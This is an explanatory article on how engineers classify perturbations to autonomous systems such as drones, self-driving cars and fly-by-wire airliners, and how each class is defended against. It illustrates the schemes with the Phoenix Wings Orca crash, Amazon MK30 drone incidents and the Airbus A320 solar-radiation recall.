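# Classifying perturbations to autonomous systems: natural faults, attacks and unexpected inputs, and how each is handled

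## What perturbations are and how they lead to failure

An autonomous system is a machine, such as a self-driving car, delivery drone or warehouse robot, that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts. People set its task but do not control it from moment to moment. A perturbation is any event or condition, inside or outside the machine, that can make it behave incorrectly, such as a worn bearing, a bug in a software update, a forged satellite signal, a cable strung over a garden, or a technician leaving a switch in the wrong position. Engineers sort perturbations into classes because they need different remedies. For example, a spare altimeter lets a drone keep measuring its altitude when the first one breaks, but does not help it avoid a cable.

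### The control loop

A delivery drone repeats four steps many times a second. It senses by taking readings from a satellite receiver, motion sensors and perhaps a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. It estimates its position, speed and tilt from those readings, plans its next movement, and acts by changing the speed of its propellers. The next readings reflect the resulting movement, and this feedback lets the drone correct for a gust of wind. The same loop also lets a wrong sensor reading affect the speed of the propellers.

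Bulusu (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of faults and attacks in machines whose software controls a physical process, writes the loop as two equations, with time divided into steps numbered k:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k))

y(k) = h(x(k), v(k))

| Symbol | Meaning | In the drone |
|---|---|---|
| x(k) | the true state at step k | position, height, speed, tilt |
| u(k) | the control input | commands to the motors |
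| w(k) | a disturbance acting on the machine | a gust |
| f | the rule that turns one state into the next | weight, aerodynamics, motor response |
| y(k) | the measurement | height according to the lidar |
| v(k) | a disturbance acting on the measurement | electrical noise, dust near the sensor |
| h | the rule that turns a state into a measurement | how a height becomes a lidar reading |

The software never has access to x itself, only to y, so it keeps an estimate, x̂, and computes its commands from that estimate and the current goal. Before each new reading arrives, it uses its model of f to predict the state and its model of h to predict the reading. The gap between the actual and the predicted reading is the residual:

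r(k) = y(k) − h(x̂(k|k−1), 0)

Here x̂(k|k−1) is the estimate for step k from data up to step k−1, and the zero stands for a measurement free of noise.

Suppose a drone is descending at 2 metres per second and takes ten height readings a second. Its estimator predicts a height of 65.8 metres and the lidar gives 65.9. The difference, called the residual, is 0.1 metres, which is ordinary noise. If the lidar instead gives zero, the residual is −65.8 metres, and a detector that raises an alarm when the size of the residual exceeds a threshold, say one metre, will catch it. Without such a check, the estimator uses the false reading to correct its prediction, commonly by adding a fixed fraction of the residual. If that fraction is 0.3, ten zero readings in a row pull the estimated height below 2 metres within a second, while the drone is still about 64 metres up.

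In a similar case on 16 December 2024, two MK30 delivery drones cut power to their propellers in the air at an Amazon test range in Oregon. One was at 66 metres and the other, four minutes later, was at about 56. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), false lidar readings had led the software to register a landing. Amazon declined to describe how its altitude sensing works, so outsiders cannot tell whether the software compared the readings with a prediction.

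A large residual shows that the sensor reading and the model's prediction differ, but either could be wrong. The model could be wrong, for instance, when the drone carries a heavier parcel than the model accounts for. A small residual doesn't prove that the system is healthy, because an attacker who knows the model can choose false readings that keep the residual under the threshold, as Bulusu shows.

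### Three classes of perturbation

*Grand Challenges in Resilience* (Bagchi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2019) grew out of a workshop on resilience that the US National Science Foundation sponsored at Purdue University in March 2019. It names three forms of perturbation that an autonomous system has to withstand. The first is natural failures of hardware or software, for which the paper lists causes including bugs, ageing, misconfiguration, programs competing for shared computing resources, and even downtime for planned upgrades. The second is maliciously induced failures, or attacks. The third is unexpected inputs, the unpredictable data that reach a machine because it works in the physical world and among people.

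Bagchi and colleagues place the attacker outside the system, whereas *Resilient Cyberphysical Systems and their Application Drivers* (Chaterji, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2020), a companion paper with several of the same contributors, includes insiders such as a system operator. Both papers give the scheme only a sentence or two before moving on to research problems. The scheme defines a scope rather than a full taxonomy, and rival schemes divide perturbations differently.

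The scheme classifies perturbations by origin, which is often the last thing people learn about a failure. *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable* (Betz, 2026) reports that an Amazon drone hit power lines and a residential garage in suburban Detroit in November 2026, and federal regulators opened an investigation. The cable in the flight path looks like an unexpected input, but the crash would count as a natural failure if a broken sensor turned out to have kept the software from detecting the cable.

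Bagchi and colleagues also divide the outcomes of unhandled perturbations into hard failures, in which the software crashes or hangs, and soft failures, in which a time-sensitive program misses a deadline. Soft failures can still be serious, since a drone that corrects its tilt half a second late may well fall. The two categories don't cover cases like the one in Oregon, where, according to the published account, the motors were wrongly commanded to stop and no program needed to crash or run late. In the older vocabulary of dependable computing, this is a content failure, and that vocabulary describes the whole path to such an outcome more exactly.

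### From fault to failure

The definitions of failure, error and fault used here come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's total state, internal or visible from outside, that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. The cause is "adjudged" because somebody has to decide how far back to trace the causes.

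An accident in Warwickshire, England, on 25 March 2025 shows the whole chain from perturbation to failure, because the aircraft recorded it. The aircraft was a Phoenix Wings Orca, a 38.9-kilogram uncrewed cargo aircraft that was shuttling between a farm and a field beside a hospital (Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, AAIB, 2025). A remote pilot controlled it from a ground station some miles away. A second pilot, at the hospital, held a safety controller with a switch to arm or disarm the aircraft. Disarming cuts power to the motors so that people on the ground can approach.

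The manufacturer had foreseen that the aircraft might fly into range of a safety controller set to "disarm", so the aircraft's software was supposed to ignore the signal until the switch had moved from disarm to arm and back again. In November 2024, an update added a filter with a 200-millisecond delay to suppress glitches in the controller's signal. The filter stopped this protection from working, and the manufacturer had not tested that case.

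The aircraft flew back into range twice on the day of the accident with the switch at "arm", and landed normally both times. The third time, the switch was at "disarm", and the motors stopped almost at once. The aircraft held its height briefly, stalled, and fell from 60 metres into a wood open to the public, about 250 metres from an outdoor activity centre, without hurting anyone.

The flaw in the filter was a fault. The value "disarmed", stored in the aircraft's computer during flight, was the error, and the loss of power was the failure. The error that stopped the motors also disabled the parachute. The Orca's parachute opens automatically when the aircraft descends faster than 2,000 feet per minute, and this one reached about 3,000, but the parachute's triggers work only while the software has the aircraft recorded as armed.

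Such chains can repeat at every level of a machine, since the failure of one component is a fault for the component that depends on it. For example, a false lidar reading is a failure of the lidar and a fault for the flight computer. Usage differs as a result, and Bulusu calls any deviation in a sensor, actuator or software signal a fault, even when it is also a failure of the component that produced it.

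Avižienis and colleagues call a fault active while it produces an error and dormant the rest of the time. Most internal faults alternate between the two states. The flaw in the Orca's filter lay dormant until the aircraft made first contact in flight with a controller set to "disarm". When the manufacturer reproduced these conditions after the accident, the aircraft disarmed immediately. The accident aircraft had made 119 earlier flights without an accident, but they were a poor test for this fault because none of them met those conditions.

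The switch was also a fault, an external one, and it could do harm only because the filter was flawed. An internal fault that lets an external fault do harm is called a vulnerability. The term comes from security, where the typical example is a program that lets an intruder in because it fails to check the length of its input. Avižienis and colleagues point out that missing shielding lets radiation into a circuit in much the same way. They write in one place that an external fault needs a vulnerability to do harm, and in another that it usually does. The weaker claim is safer, because a falling tree can wreck a drone that has nothing wrong with it, unless we count the drone's inability to survive the impact as a vulnerability.

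The idea is useful because closing a vulnerability protects against every external fault that would have exploited it, whether or not anyone meant harm. If an attacker had set the Orca's switch, the same events would have followed inside the aircraft, but the three-class scheme would have called it an attack. The actual incident falls into two of the classes, since it involved both a bug and an unexpected input from a person.

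The Oregon crashes are harder to classify. Claims Journal, drawing on documents from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, describes an update that made the lidar more prone to errors in rain. Rain would then be the external fault, and the update would have created the vulnerability. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the board's statement of probable cause, which mentions the update and the wrong altitude but not rain. If that statement is complete, an internal fault was enough to cause the crashes.

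### Means of defence

Avižienis and colleagues group the defences into four means:

- Fault prevention keeps faults from occurring or entering the system, for example through strict programming rules.
- Fault removal finds and corrects the faults that get in anyway, through inspection, testing and maintenance.
- Fault forecasting estimates how many faults remain, how often new ones will occur and what they would lead to.
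- Fault tolerance keeps an active fault from ending in a failure, by detecting the error and recovering from it.

None of these methods works perfectly, so a system needs all of them. The Orca's manufacturer forecast the right scenario and wrote software to tolerate it. Prevention failed when the update broke that software, and removal failed because nobody repeated the test. The parachute, the last layer of tolerance, depended on the same value that had gone wrong. Avižienis and colleagues warn that tolerance mechanisms need protection from the faults that might affect them. Afterwards the manufacturer corrected the filter, and the operator added a check that both pilots' switches match.

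Fault tolerance also depends on assumptions about which faults will occur. Amazon's earlier drone, the MK27, had a lidar and two metal prongs that pressed in on touchdown, and it registered a landing only if two of these three sensors agreed. The MK30 has no prongs. People familiar with the design told Bloomberg, in an article republished by Claims Journal, that the earlier design might have prevented the Oregon crashes. Amazon called the reporting misleading and said it had found other ways to replicate the sensors. Two-of-three voting assumes that the sensors will not all be wrong at once. It can overrule one false lidar reading, but it would not have helped the Orca, whose sensors were working correctly.

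Bagchi and colleagues divide the same subject by when the work happens. Resilience by design is the work done before deployment to make a system withstand a large set of quantifiable perturbations. Resilience by reaction happens during operation and lets the system recover quickly after a perturbation causes a failure. Prevention is part of resilience by design. Tolerance involves both, because engineers must build in beforehand whatever the system will do during operation, such as opening a parachute or handing control to a simpler, more trusted program.

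Chaterji and colleagues argue that design can protect only against problems that existing knowledge predicts, and that over-engineering a system for imagined problems may make it more fragile when a different one occurs. They expect engineers to build what they learn from reacting to problems in one version into the design of the next. Reaction, however, depends on a correct diagnosis. Bagchi and colleagues give the example of a network that is losing data. Sending redundant data may help if a router is faulty, but it makes the problem worse if the cause is congestion.

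### Where a system may operate, and how it stops

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021) defines a driving system's operational design domain (ODD). In the wording that ACT Research quotes, this is "the specific conditions" for which the makers designed the system, typically including roads, weather and speeds. A system can encounter unexpected inputs inside its domain as well as outside it. For example, overhead cables can be unexpected inputs for delivery drones, even though they are an ordinary part of the suburbs where the drones work.

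In J3016, the minimal risk condition is a stable, stopped condition that a vehicle enters when it cannot or should not continue its trip. For drones and other machines that cannot stop where they are, the definition has to be broadened to the safest state available. Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) called the term ambiguous, and the wording is still changing. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that a UN forum had approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. A May proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs was to replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table of the draft with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

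The safest state for a machine depends on where it is. A car can usually stop, but a drone in flight has to come down first. Amazon's MK30 can make what the company calls a safe contingent landing. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* describes how the drone switches to vertical flight and scans the ground for a clear spot. One drone did this after clipping an internet cable in Waco, Texas, according to Amazon's account in Fox Business' *Amazon investigated by FAA after delivery drone strikes internet cable*. An Orca on the grass is safest when "disarmed", with no power to the motors, but at 60 metres that same state brought the aircraft down.

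## How the main classification schemes divide perturbations

Classification schemes differ in whether they sort perturbations by cause, by the weakness inside the machine, by the part where the trouble first appears, or by the kind of situation the machine has to handle. Engineers would classify the two problems in the Orca accident, a flawed filter and a switch left at "disarm", differently depending on the scheme they used. The choice of scheme affects who works on a problem and which methods they use.

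### Eight viewpoints on a fault

Avižienis and colleagues look at every fault from eight viewpoints, each with two possible values. For the flaw in the Orca's filter, the viewpoints give this description:

| Viewpoint | Possible values | Flaw in the Orca's filter |
|---|---|---|
| Phase of creation | development or operational | development |
| System boundary | internal or external | internal |
| Cause | natural or human-made | human-made |
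| Dimension | hardware or software | software |
| Objective | malicious or nonmalicious | nonmalicious |
| Intent | deliberate or nondeliberate | nondeliberate |
| Capability | accidental or incompetence | undecided |
| Persistence | permanent or transient | permanent |

A flaw introduced by an update counts as a development fault, because Avižienis and colleagues treat every modification as maintenance, and maintenance as a form of development. Intent separates mistakes, which people make without noticing, from bad decisions, which they make on purpose without foreseeing the harm. Capability is whether the people involved were competent to do the work. Avižienis and colleagues expect that a board of inquiry or a court will often have to decide this when a fault leads to injuries or large losses.

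Bad decisions often come from trade-offs with cost or performance, and people tend to recognise them as faults only after something goes wrong. If Amazon's removal of the metal prongs from its delivery drone contributed to the Oregon crashes, which Amazon disputes, it would be a deliberate, nonmalicious development fault.

Eight two-way choices give 2⁸ = 256 combinations, but most make no sense. Nature has no objective, intent or competence, so those three choices don't apply to natural faults. Natural faults are also physical by definition, so they affect only hardware. That leaves phase, boundary and persistence, which give eight combinations. External faults arise only once a system is in use, which rules out two of these, and production defects form one class instead of two. The five remaining classes are production defects, permanent and transient deterioration inside the machine, and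 permanent and transient interference from outside.

Malicious faults make up six classes, because intent and capability do not divide them further. Another 20 classes cover faults caused by people who meant no harm, ten for mistakes and ten for bad decisions. The scheme has 31 classes in total. The counts reflect how finely it divides each kind of fault, not how often the faults occur. Avižienis and colleagues allow that people may identify more combinations later.

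The 31 classes also fall into three partly overlapping groups. Development faults arise while people build or modify the system, physical faults affect hardware, and interaction faults come from outside during use. For example, a manufacturing defect in a chip is both a development and a physical fault, and a cosmic ray that strikes a chip in flight is both a physical and an interaction fault.

The overlap is useful because faults with different causes can have the same effect on a machine. Avižienis and colleagues give the example of an attacker who heats a computer's memory with a hairdryer until errors in it let him past the software's security. A cosmic ray can flip the same bit. Designers of memory that corrects single flipped bits don't need to know the cause, because the correction works the same way in both cases. The cause does matter when estimating how often bits will flip, since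 cosmic rays arrive at random and an attacker chooses when to act.

The taxonomy is most useful when people writing a specification must decide which classes of fault a system has to withstand. It is slow to apply after an accident because several of its viewpoints require knowing what people intended.

### Division by cause in the road-vehicle standards

Carmakers use a coarser division, which assigns each cause of harm to one or more technical standards. In ISO 21448, a standard on what engineers call the safety of the intended functionality, ISO (2022), the International Organization for Standardization, sets out the division in a table. In condensed form, it reads:

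| Source | Cause of the hazardous event | Standards |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle's systems | Faults in electrical and electronic systems | ISO 26262 |
| | Functional insufficiencies, including those of AI-based algorithms | ISO 21448 |
| | A confusing or overloading user interface | ISO 21448 and a European statement of principles |
| | The technology itself, such as a lidar beam that damages eyes | Specific standards, such as IEC 60825 |
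| Outside factors | Reasonably foreseeable misuse by users or other road users | ISO 21448, ISO 26262 |
| | Attacks that exploit security vulnerabilities | ISO/SAE 21434 |
| | Active infrastructure, communication between vehicles, other external systems | ISO 21448, ISO 26262, ISO 20077, IEC 61508 |
| | Surroundings, such as weather, other road users and electromagnetic interference | ISO 21448, ISO 26262 and standards on electrical disturbances |

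ISO 26262 covers both random hardware faults and systematic faults. Engineers who apply it assume that the intended function is safe and look for faults that could make the car deviate from it. This approach misses cases where the car does harm even though all its parts work as designed.

ISO gives the example of an automatic emergency brake that mistakes a road sign on a highway for a vehicle ahead and stops the car, although nothing has broken. The system's inaccurate recognition is a functional insufficiency, and the circumstances that led it to misread the sign are the triggering condition. ISO calls this kind of weakness a performance insufficiency. A sensor's limited range is another example. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in what the designers specified. For example, if they left out an uncommon road sign, the car has no proper way to handle it.

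ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be seen as systematic faults, which would put them under ISO 26262, but it treats them separately because they need different measures. A programmer can find many coding errors by comparing the program with its specification, but this comparison cannot reveal a road sign that the specification omits. To find such gaps, ISO recommends testing many scenarios, injecting possible triggering conditions, running long-term driving trials and monitoring vehicles in use. Once the designers add the missing sign to the specification, a bug that keeps the car from recognising it counts as an ordinary systematic fault.

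ISO 21448 covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, whether direct or indirect. Direct misuse can be a triggering condition, as when a driver switches on a highway function in a town and the car then ignores a stop sign. Indirect misuse, such as falling asleep while supervising the car, makes an accident harder to avoid but does not cause the car's own hazardous behaviour. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats and "feature abuse", meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use.

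The table assigns attacks to ISO/SAE 21434 when they exploit a security vulnerability. Deliberately misleading a car without exploiting a weakness in its security may therefore fall outside both standards, depending on how broadly one reads "vulnerability". The overlaps are less troubling, since two teams that both consider the effects of rain will at worst duplicate some work. ISO 21448 also applies only to road vehicles in series production, so makers of drones and warehouse robots would have to borrow its ideas.

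### Origin, layer and effect

Cause is only one of the coordinates in the scheme that Bulusu proposed in December 2025. It describes each disturbance by three values:

- its origin, which is unintentional, adversarial or control-semantic, the last meaning a mismatch between the software's model and reality
- the layer where it first becomes visible or actionable, which is the physical process, sensors, estimator, controller, firmware or network
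- its effect, which is value corruption, timing perturbation or model mismatch

This makes 3 × 6 × 3 = 54 possible combinations. Bulusu classifies a forged satellite signal under adversarial, sensors and value corruption. False messages on a car's CAN bus, the network that links its control units, fall under adversarial, network and value corruption. If the attacker delays genuine messages instead, only the effect changes, from value corruption to timing perturbation.

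The control-semantic origin covers cases in which every part works but the software's assumptions about the machine are wrong. One of Bulusu's examples is a drone whose payload changes while its controller keeps the old settings. His simplified model of the control loop, without disturbances, is x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k), where x(k) is now the deviation from the desired state, A describes how the machine moves without commands and B describes how it responds to them. The controller sets the command u(k) to −Kx̂(k), a correction proportional to the estimated deviation x̂(k). If the estimate is accurate, each step multiplies the deviation by A − BK.

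Suppose all three are single numbers, with A = 1.2, B = 1 and K = 0.9. The multiplier is then 0.3, so a deviation of 10 centimetres shrinks to 3 centimetres after one step and 0.9 centimetres after two. If a new payload raises A to 2 and K stays the same, the multiplier becomes 1.1 and the deviation grows by a tenth at every step, even though the sensors are accurate and the controller works as programmed. Bulusu warns that monitors checking individual values may not raise an alarm until the machine is already critically unstable.

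If an attacker changed the payload, the origin would be adversarial, but the effect would still be a model mismatch. Separating origin from effect lets engineers see that one remedy, such as a controller that adapts to the new weight, could work whether or not the change was deliberate.

The scheme is most useful for showing what a set of defences covers. Bulusu uses it to examine Simplex, an architecture in which a simple, trusted controller takes over when a complex one commands something dangerous. Simplex protects the controller and firmware layers but does not address forged sensor signals or timing faults. He finds the most research on adversarial corruption of values at the sensors and little on manipulation of the physical process. He based these ratings on his own judgement of a selection of representative systems, not on a count of the whole literature.

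The three axes are not fully independent, although Bulusu describes them as orthogonal. A control-semantic origin is by definition a mismatch between model and reality, so its effect will usually be a model mismatch. Unintentional and control-semantic origins are also hard to tell apart. Bulusu places MAYDAY, a tool that traces the causes of drone crashes, under control-semantic in one table and under unintentional in another. He also lists actuators among the layers affected by Stuxnet, the malware that attacked Iranian centrifuges, although they are not one of his six layers.

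### Situations in the UN driving rules

Regulators who approve a vehicle want to know whether it behaves safely in the situations it will meet, and the newest international rules use a scheme built around that question. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), hosted by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), writes common rules for vehicles. UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), which accompanies the rules on automated driving systems (ADS), covers a vehicle's performance in nominal, critical and failure situations.

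An earlier EU law on fully automated vehicles, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), defines test scenarios under the same three names. Its definitions do not bind the UN, but they show how such a division can work:

- Nominal scenarios are reasonably foreseeable situations inside the operational design domain, without critical interactions with other traffic.
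- Critical scenarios involve either very improbable conditions or operational insufficiencies, and lead to emergency operation. They include heavy rain, low sun that dazzles the cameras, human factors and communication problems.
- Failure scenarios involve the failure of a component of the driving system or the vehicle. Operation may stay normal if the vehicle still meets the minimum level of safety.

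A failed sensor with a working spare would therefore count as a failure scenario in which the car can still drive normally. The critical category includes heavy rain because cameras work poorly in it, even though it is common in many places, and edge cases because they are rare. None of the three categories is reserved for attacks, and the UN has a separate regulation on cyber security, No. 155.

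As of early December 2026, UN Regulation No. 185, on the approval of vehicles with automated driving systems, is still a draft. WP.29 adopted its text at its session of 22 to 26 June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), and on 30 July the United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the underlying 1958 agreement of the draft. Unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027. It will not apply in a country that has objected or given notice that it does not intend to apply it. UN News had reported that the new rules would probably enter into force in about a month, which was too early for Regulation No. 185.

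A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, falls under a different agreement, from 1998, to which the United States is a party. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, each party to that agreement is expected to begin adopting some or all of such a regulation into its national rules. A party that finds it cannot do so explains why in writing.

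The boundaries between the situations matter because manufacturers have a large part in drawing them. According to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group told the March session that the rules rely less on strict pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring of vehicles in service, and a safety case (a structured argument that the vehicle is safe). The EU law also requires manufacturers to document how they selected their nominal, critical and failure scenarios. A manufacturer that treats a rare kind of roadworks as nominal must show that its cars handle it in normal operation.

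### Five events in every scheme

The table below applies each scheme to the same events to make the differences between schemes easier to see. The driving situations follow the EU definitions.

| Event | Three classes | Eight viewpoints | Road-vehicle standards | Origin, layer, effect | Driving situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cosmic ray flips a bit in memory | Natural failure | Natural, external, hardware: a physical and an interaction fault | ISO 26262 | Unintentional, firmware, value | Failure |
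| A clock drifts | Natural failure | Natural and internal if the crystal ages; human-made if rounding errors add up | ISO 26262 | Unintentional, layer depends on the clock, timing | Failure |
| A forged satellite signal shifts the vehicle's position | Attack | Malicious and external: an interaction fault | ISO/SAE 21434 | Adversarial, sensors, value | No category of its own; critical by its effect |
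| A car meets an unfamiliar kind of road closure | Unexpected input | Omission in the specification: a development fault | ISO 21448 | Control-semantic, no clear layer, model mismatch | Nominal or critical |
| A passer-by puts a traffic cone on a robotaxi's bonnet to stop it | Attack or unexpected input | Malicious and external: an interaction fault | Unclear | Adversarial, sensors, no clear effect | Critical |

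Avižienis and colleagues name cosmic rays as external natural faults, and Bulusu lists clock drift as unintentional and also classifies the forged signal. The other entries are inferred from the published definitions, and a few are debatable.

The clock can drift because its crystal oscillator ages, or because rounding errors in the software accumulate, as happened in a Patriot missile battery in 1991. Avižienis and colleagues classify the ageing crystal as a natural fault and the rounding as a development fault. Bulusu's scheme assigns both the same origin and the same effect. Knowing the effect is enough for someone trying to keep the vehicle safe in the next few seconds, but an engineer repairing it needs to know the cause.

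The word "natural" has two meanings in these schemes. Bagchi and colleagues apply it to bugs, misconfiguration and even planned downtime. Avižienis and colleagues limit it to faults that involve no human participation, so they class a wrong setting as a human-made fault that arises during operation. They do not count a planned halt as a failure, because someone with authority ordered it. An engineer who groups misconfiguration with wear may put too much trust in spares. Worn parts tend to fail one at a time, so a spare can take over, but if a technician enters the same wrong setting in three redundant computers, all three go wrong together.

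Insiders cause a similar difficulty. Chaterji and colleagues count them as attackers, but Bagchi and colleagues do not. Avižienis and colleagues draw the boundary around the machine instead of the organisation that runs it, so an operator who exceeds his rights is an external attacker, while a developer who hides a trapdoor in the code creates an internal, malicious development fault. This arrangement is more useful because the two require different defences. Limiting an operator's access does not protect against a trapdoor that was in the software before delivery.

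The road closure is hard to classify under any scheme that requires a fault outside the car, because the road crew did its job correctly and the sensors may have detected every barrier. Avižienis and colleagues allow for omissions in the description of the environment where a system will be used, so under their scheme the fault is in the specification. ISO's scheme is easier to apply because it classifies the closure as a triggering condition, and nobody has to be at fault. Bulusu's six layers include neither perception nor route planning, where a car's error would most likely occur. Under the EU definitions, the closure is nominal if it was reasonably foreseeable and critical if it was an edge case.

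The cone is the hardest to classify. In the 2004 taxonomy, it is a malicious fault, because halting a service is one of the goals that Avižienis and colleagues list for such faults. Under the ISO standards, its classification depends on whether the passer-by's act counts as feature abuse, an attack on a security vulnerability, or part of the car's surroundings. Bulusu's effects do not fit it either, because a sensor that reports the cone is giving a correct value, and the car may be right not to drive with an object on its bonnet.

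### Whether the three classes are exclusive and exhaustive

A single incident can fall into two of the three classes, as the Orca accident did. So do most successful attacks on software, because they exploit bugs, which Bagchi and colleagues count as natural failures. Investigators can avoid much of this overlap by classifying each cause separately, so that the bug is one perturbation and the attacker's message is another.

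Some single causes, such as the cone, still belong to two classes. Another example comes from Bagchi and colleagues, who discuss software that detects and rejects out-of-distribution inputs. They cite research in which an attacker alters such an unfamiliar input until the detector accepts it. The result is both an unexpected input and an attack, and the detector fails because its designers considered only unexpected inputs.

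Whether the three classes cover every perturbation depends on how broadly one defines "natural failure". The drone with the heavier payload has no broken part and no attacker, and the operator may know the parcel's exact weight. A camera may also detect pedestrians poorly at dusk, even where everyone expects them at that hour. The three classes cover both cases if one calls them design bugs and counts design bugs as natural failures. But this puts a worn bearing in the same class as a camera that meets its specification, although a spare part would help only with the bearing.

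Chaterji and colleagues go beyond the three classes, adding that even a carefully engineered design may fail because of how people interact with it, or simply because of its scale and complexity. Their abstract divides the sources of trouble differently, into outside factors, mismatches between a design and those factors, and the fragility of the design itself. Natural variation and attacks both count as outside factors in this division, so it lacks the distinction between accident and attack that is central to the three classes.

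The three classes are still a good checklist at the start of a project. A team that has planned for broken parts may not have thought about attackers or surroundings the designers never saw. The classes are much less suitable for accident statistics, because two investigators could put the same crash in different classes without either making a mistake.

Schemes that sort perturbations by cause depend on someone finding the cause, which may become harder. In October 2026, Japan presented a paper to the UN's drafting group about end-to-end driving systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decision-making. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the concerns include limited insight into how the model decides, difficulty reproducing its behaviour, and trouble finding root causes after an accident. In such a car, an investigator can no longer check perception and planning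 separately. The division by driving situation is easier to apply than the others because a tester can still set up a road closure and watch what the car does.

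## Hardware faults and wear: redundancy and fault detection

Hardware faults are easier to measure than most other perturbations. A manufacturer with thousands of motors in service knows roughly how many will fail in a year, though not when any particular one will burn out. Engineers call these random hardware faults and guard against them with spare units and checks that reveal which unit is faulty.

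### How parts go wrong

A transient fault goes away on its own. If radiation flips a bit in memory, the memory works normally again as soon as the program writes a new value there. A permanent fault, such as a burnt-out motor winding, lasts until someone repairs it. An intermittent fault goes away but returns, because its cause remains in the machine. For example, a cracked solder joint in a drone may lose contact only when the drone vibrates at a certain frequency.

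Repeating a calculation can correct an error caused by a transient fault, but not one caused by a permanent fault. To decide whether to replace a part, a machine can keep a counter that rises with each error and falls slowly while the part works correctly. A cracked joint raises the counter much further than a single stray particle does, because it causes repeated errors.

Wear and drift have no clear starting point. Bulusu lists motors that lose torque, valves that stick, and play in mechanical linkages, which creates a dead zone where small commands have no effect. A drifting sensor slowly builds up a bias, which may go unnoticed until the controller reaches its command limit or starts to oscillate.

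A single-event upset is a flipped bit caused by one energetic particle. Many of these particles are neutrons, which cosmic rays produce when they hit the atmosphere. Neutrons are about 300 times as common at 30,000 feet as at sea level, so aircraft at that height are more exposed than cars or low-flying drones. During a solar storm in November 2025, radiation at cruising altitude rose to nearly ten times its normal level. *Single Event Upset*, from the Belgian solar monitoring centre SIDC, reports an estimate of around 60 errors per hour per gigabyte of memory at the storm's peak.

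If upsets rise in proportion to radiation, there would be about six per hour in normal flight and about one every two days on the ground. These estimates are crude because types of memory differ widely. A much stronger storm could raise the number from a few per hour to thousands, according to the University of Surrey's *Extreme space weather could disrupt flights and expose passengers to high radiation* (2026).

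A manufacturing defect or ageing can also make a processor give wrong results without any error signal, which engineers call silent data corruption. The best figures come from data centres. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (2023), Wang and colleagues examined more than a million processors at the Chinese company Alibaba and found the problem in 3.61 of every 10,000. Graphics processors, which many self-driving cars use, can have the same problem. During 54 days of training its language model Llama 3 on 16,384 of them, Meta attributed six of 419 unexpected interruptions to silent data corruption. That is one for every 3.5 million processor-hours, counting only the cases Meta noticed.

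### The Airbus A320 recall

In late 2025, a suspected single-event upset in one airliner led to the recall of thousands. Although the aircraft had pilots, the autopilot was flying it at the time, and its control computers rely on the same defences as an autonomous machine's.

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230, an Airbus A320, was cruising at 35,000 feet from Cancún to Newark when its nose dropped without a command in smooth air. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. These details come from the NTSB's account, as reproduced by an independent site, NTSB Reports (2025). According to a notice from the French accident investigator BEA, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, the nose-down movement lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot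 corrected it.

On an A320, computers turn commands from the pilots or autopilot into movements of the control surfaces. Two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) control pitch and roll, and three others control the spoilers and can also move the elevators. According to Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?* (2025), the five computers check each other's calculations, and if one disagrees, the others can overrule it.

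AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* quotes JetBlue's maintenance report, which identified the second ELAC as the cause. Mechanics replaced the unit. The French notice adds that the event probably occurred while control was passing from one ELAC to the other, but it does not establish whether this switchover caused the movement or was a response to it.

On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that "intense solar radiation" might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. Airbus did not name the flight involved, but *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (Kammel and Philip, 2025) linked the warning to a JetBlue flight. Airbus's alert to airlines, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), traced the vulnerability to one hardware version, ELAC B, running software release L104. Earlier releases on the same hardware were not affected. In the worst case, the elevators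 could move without a command and overstress the aircraft's structure.

Airlines had to return to the previous release, L103+, before the next flight by loading the old software or replacing both computers. The order covered the newer "neo" models with L104, and older models only if they had upturned wingtips or a function that reduces loads on the wing.

The work took about three hours per aircraft. The US regulator, the FAA, estimated in its version of the order, *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), that about 550 of the 2,007 US-registered aircraft covered might need the change, at a labour cost of $255 each. The recall potentially affected about 6,000 aircraft worldwide, and by 1 December fewer than 100 still needed the fix, according to Airbus (2025).

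In the University of Surrey's *Expert comment* (2025), Keith Ryden and Clive Dyer called the reference to intense solar radiation "somewhat puzzling", because radiation at the aircraft's altitude was normal on 30 October. The large solar storm came almost two weeks later. SIDC thinks a cosmic ray from outside the solar system is the more plausible cause.

Prevention depends on whether the cause was a solar storm or cosmic rays. Airlines could reroute or ground aircraft during solar storms, but cosmic rays arrive all the time, so an aircraft vulnerable to them is at risk on every flight. Going back to L103+ made sense in either case.

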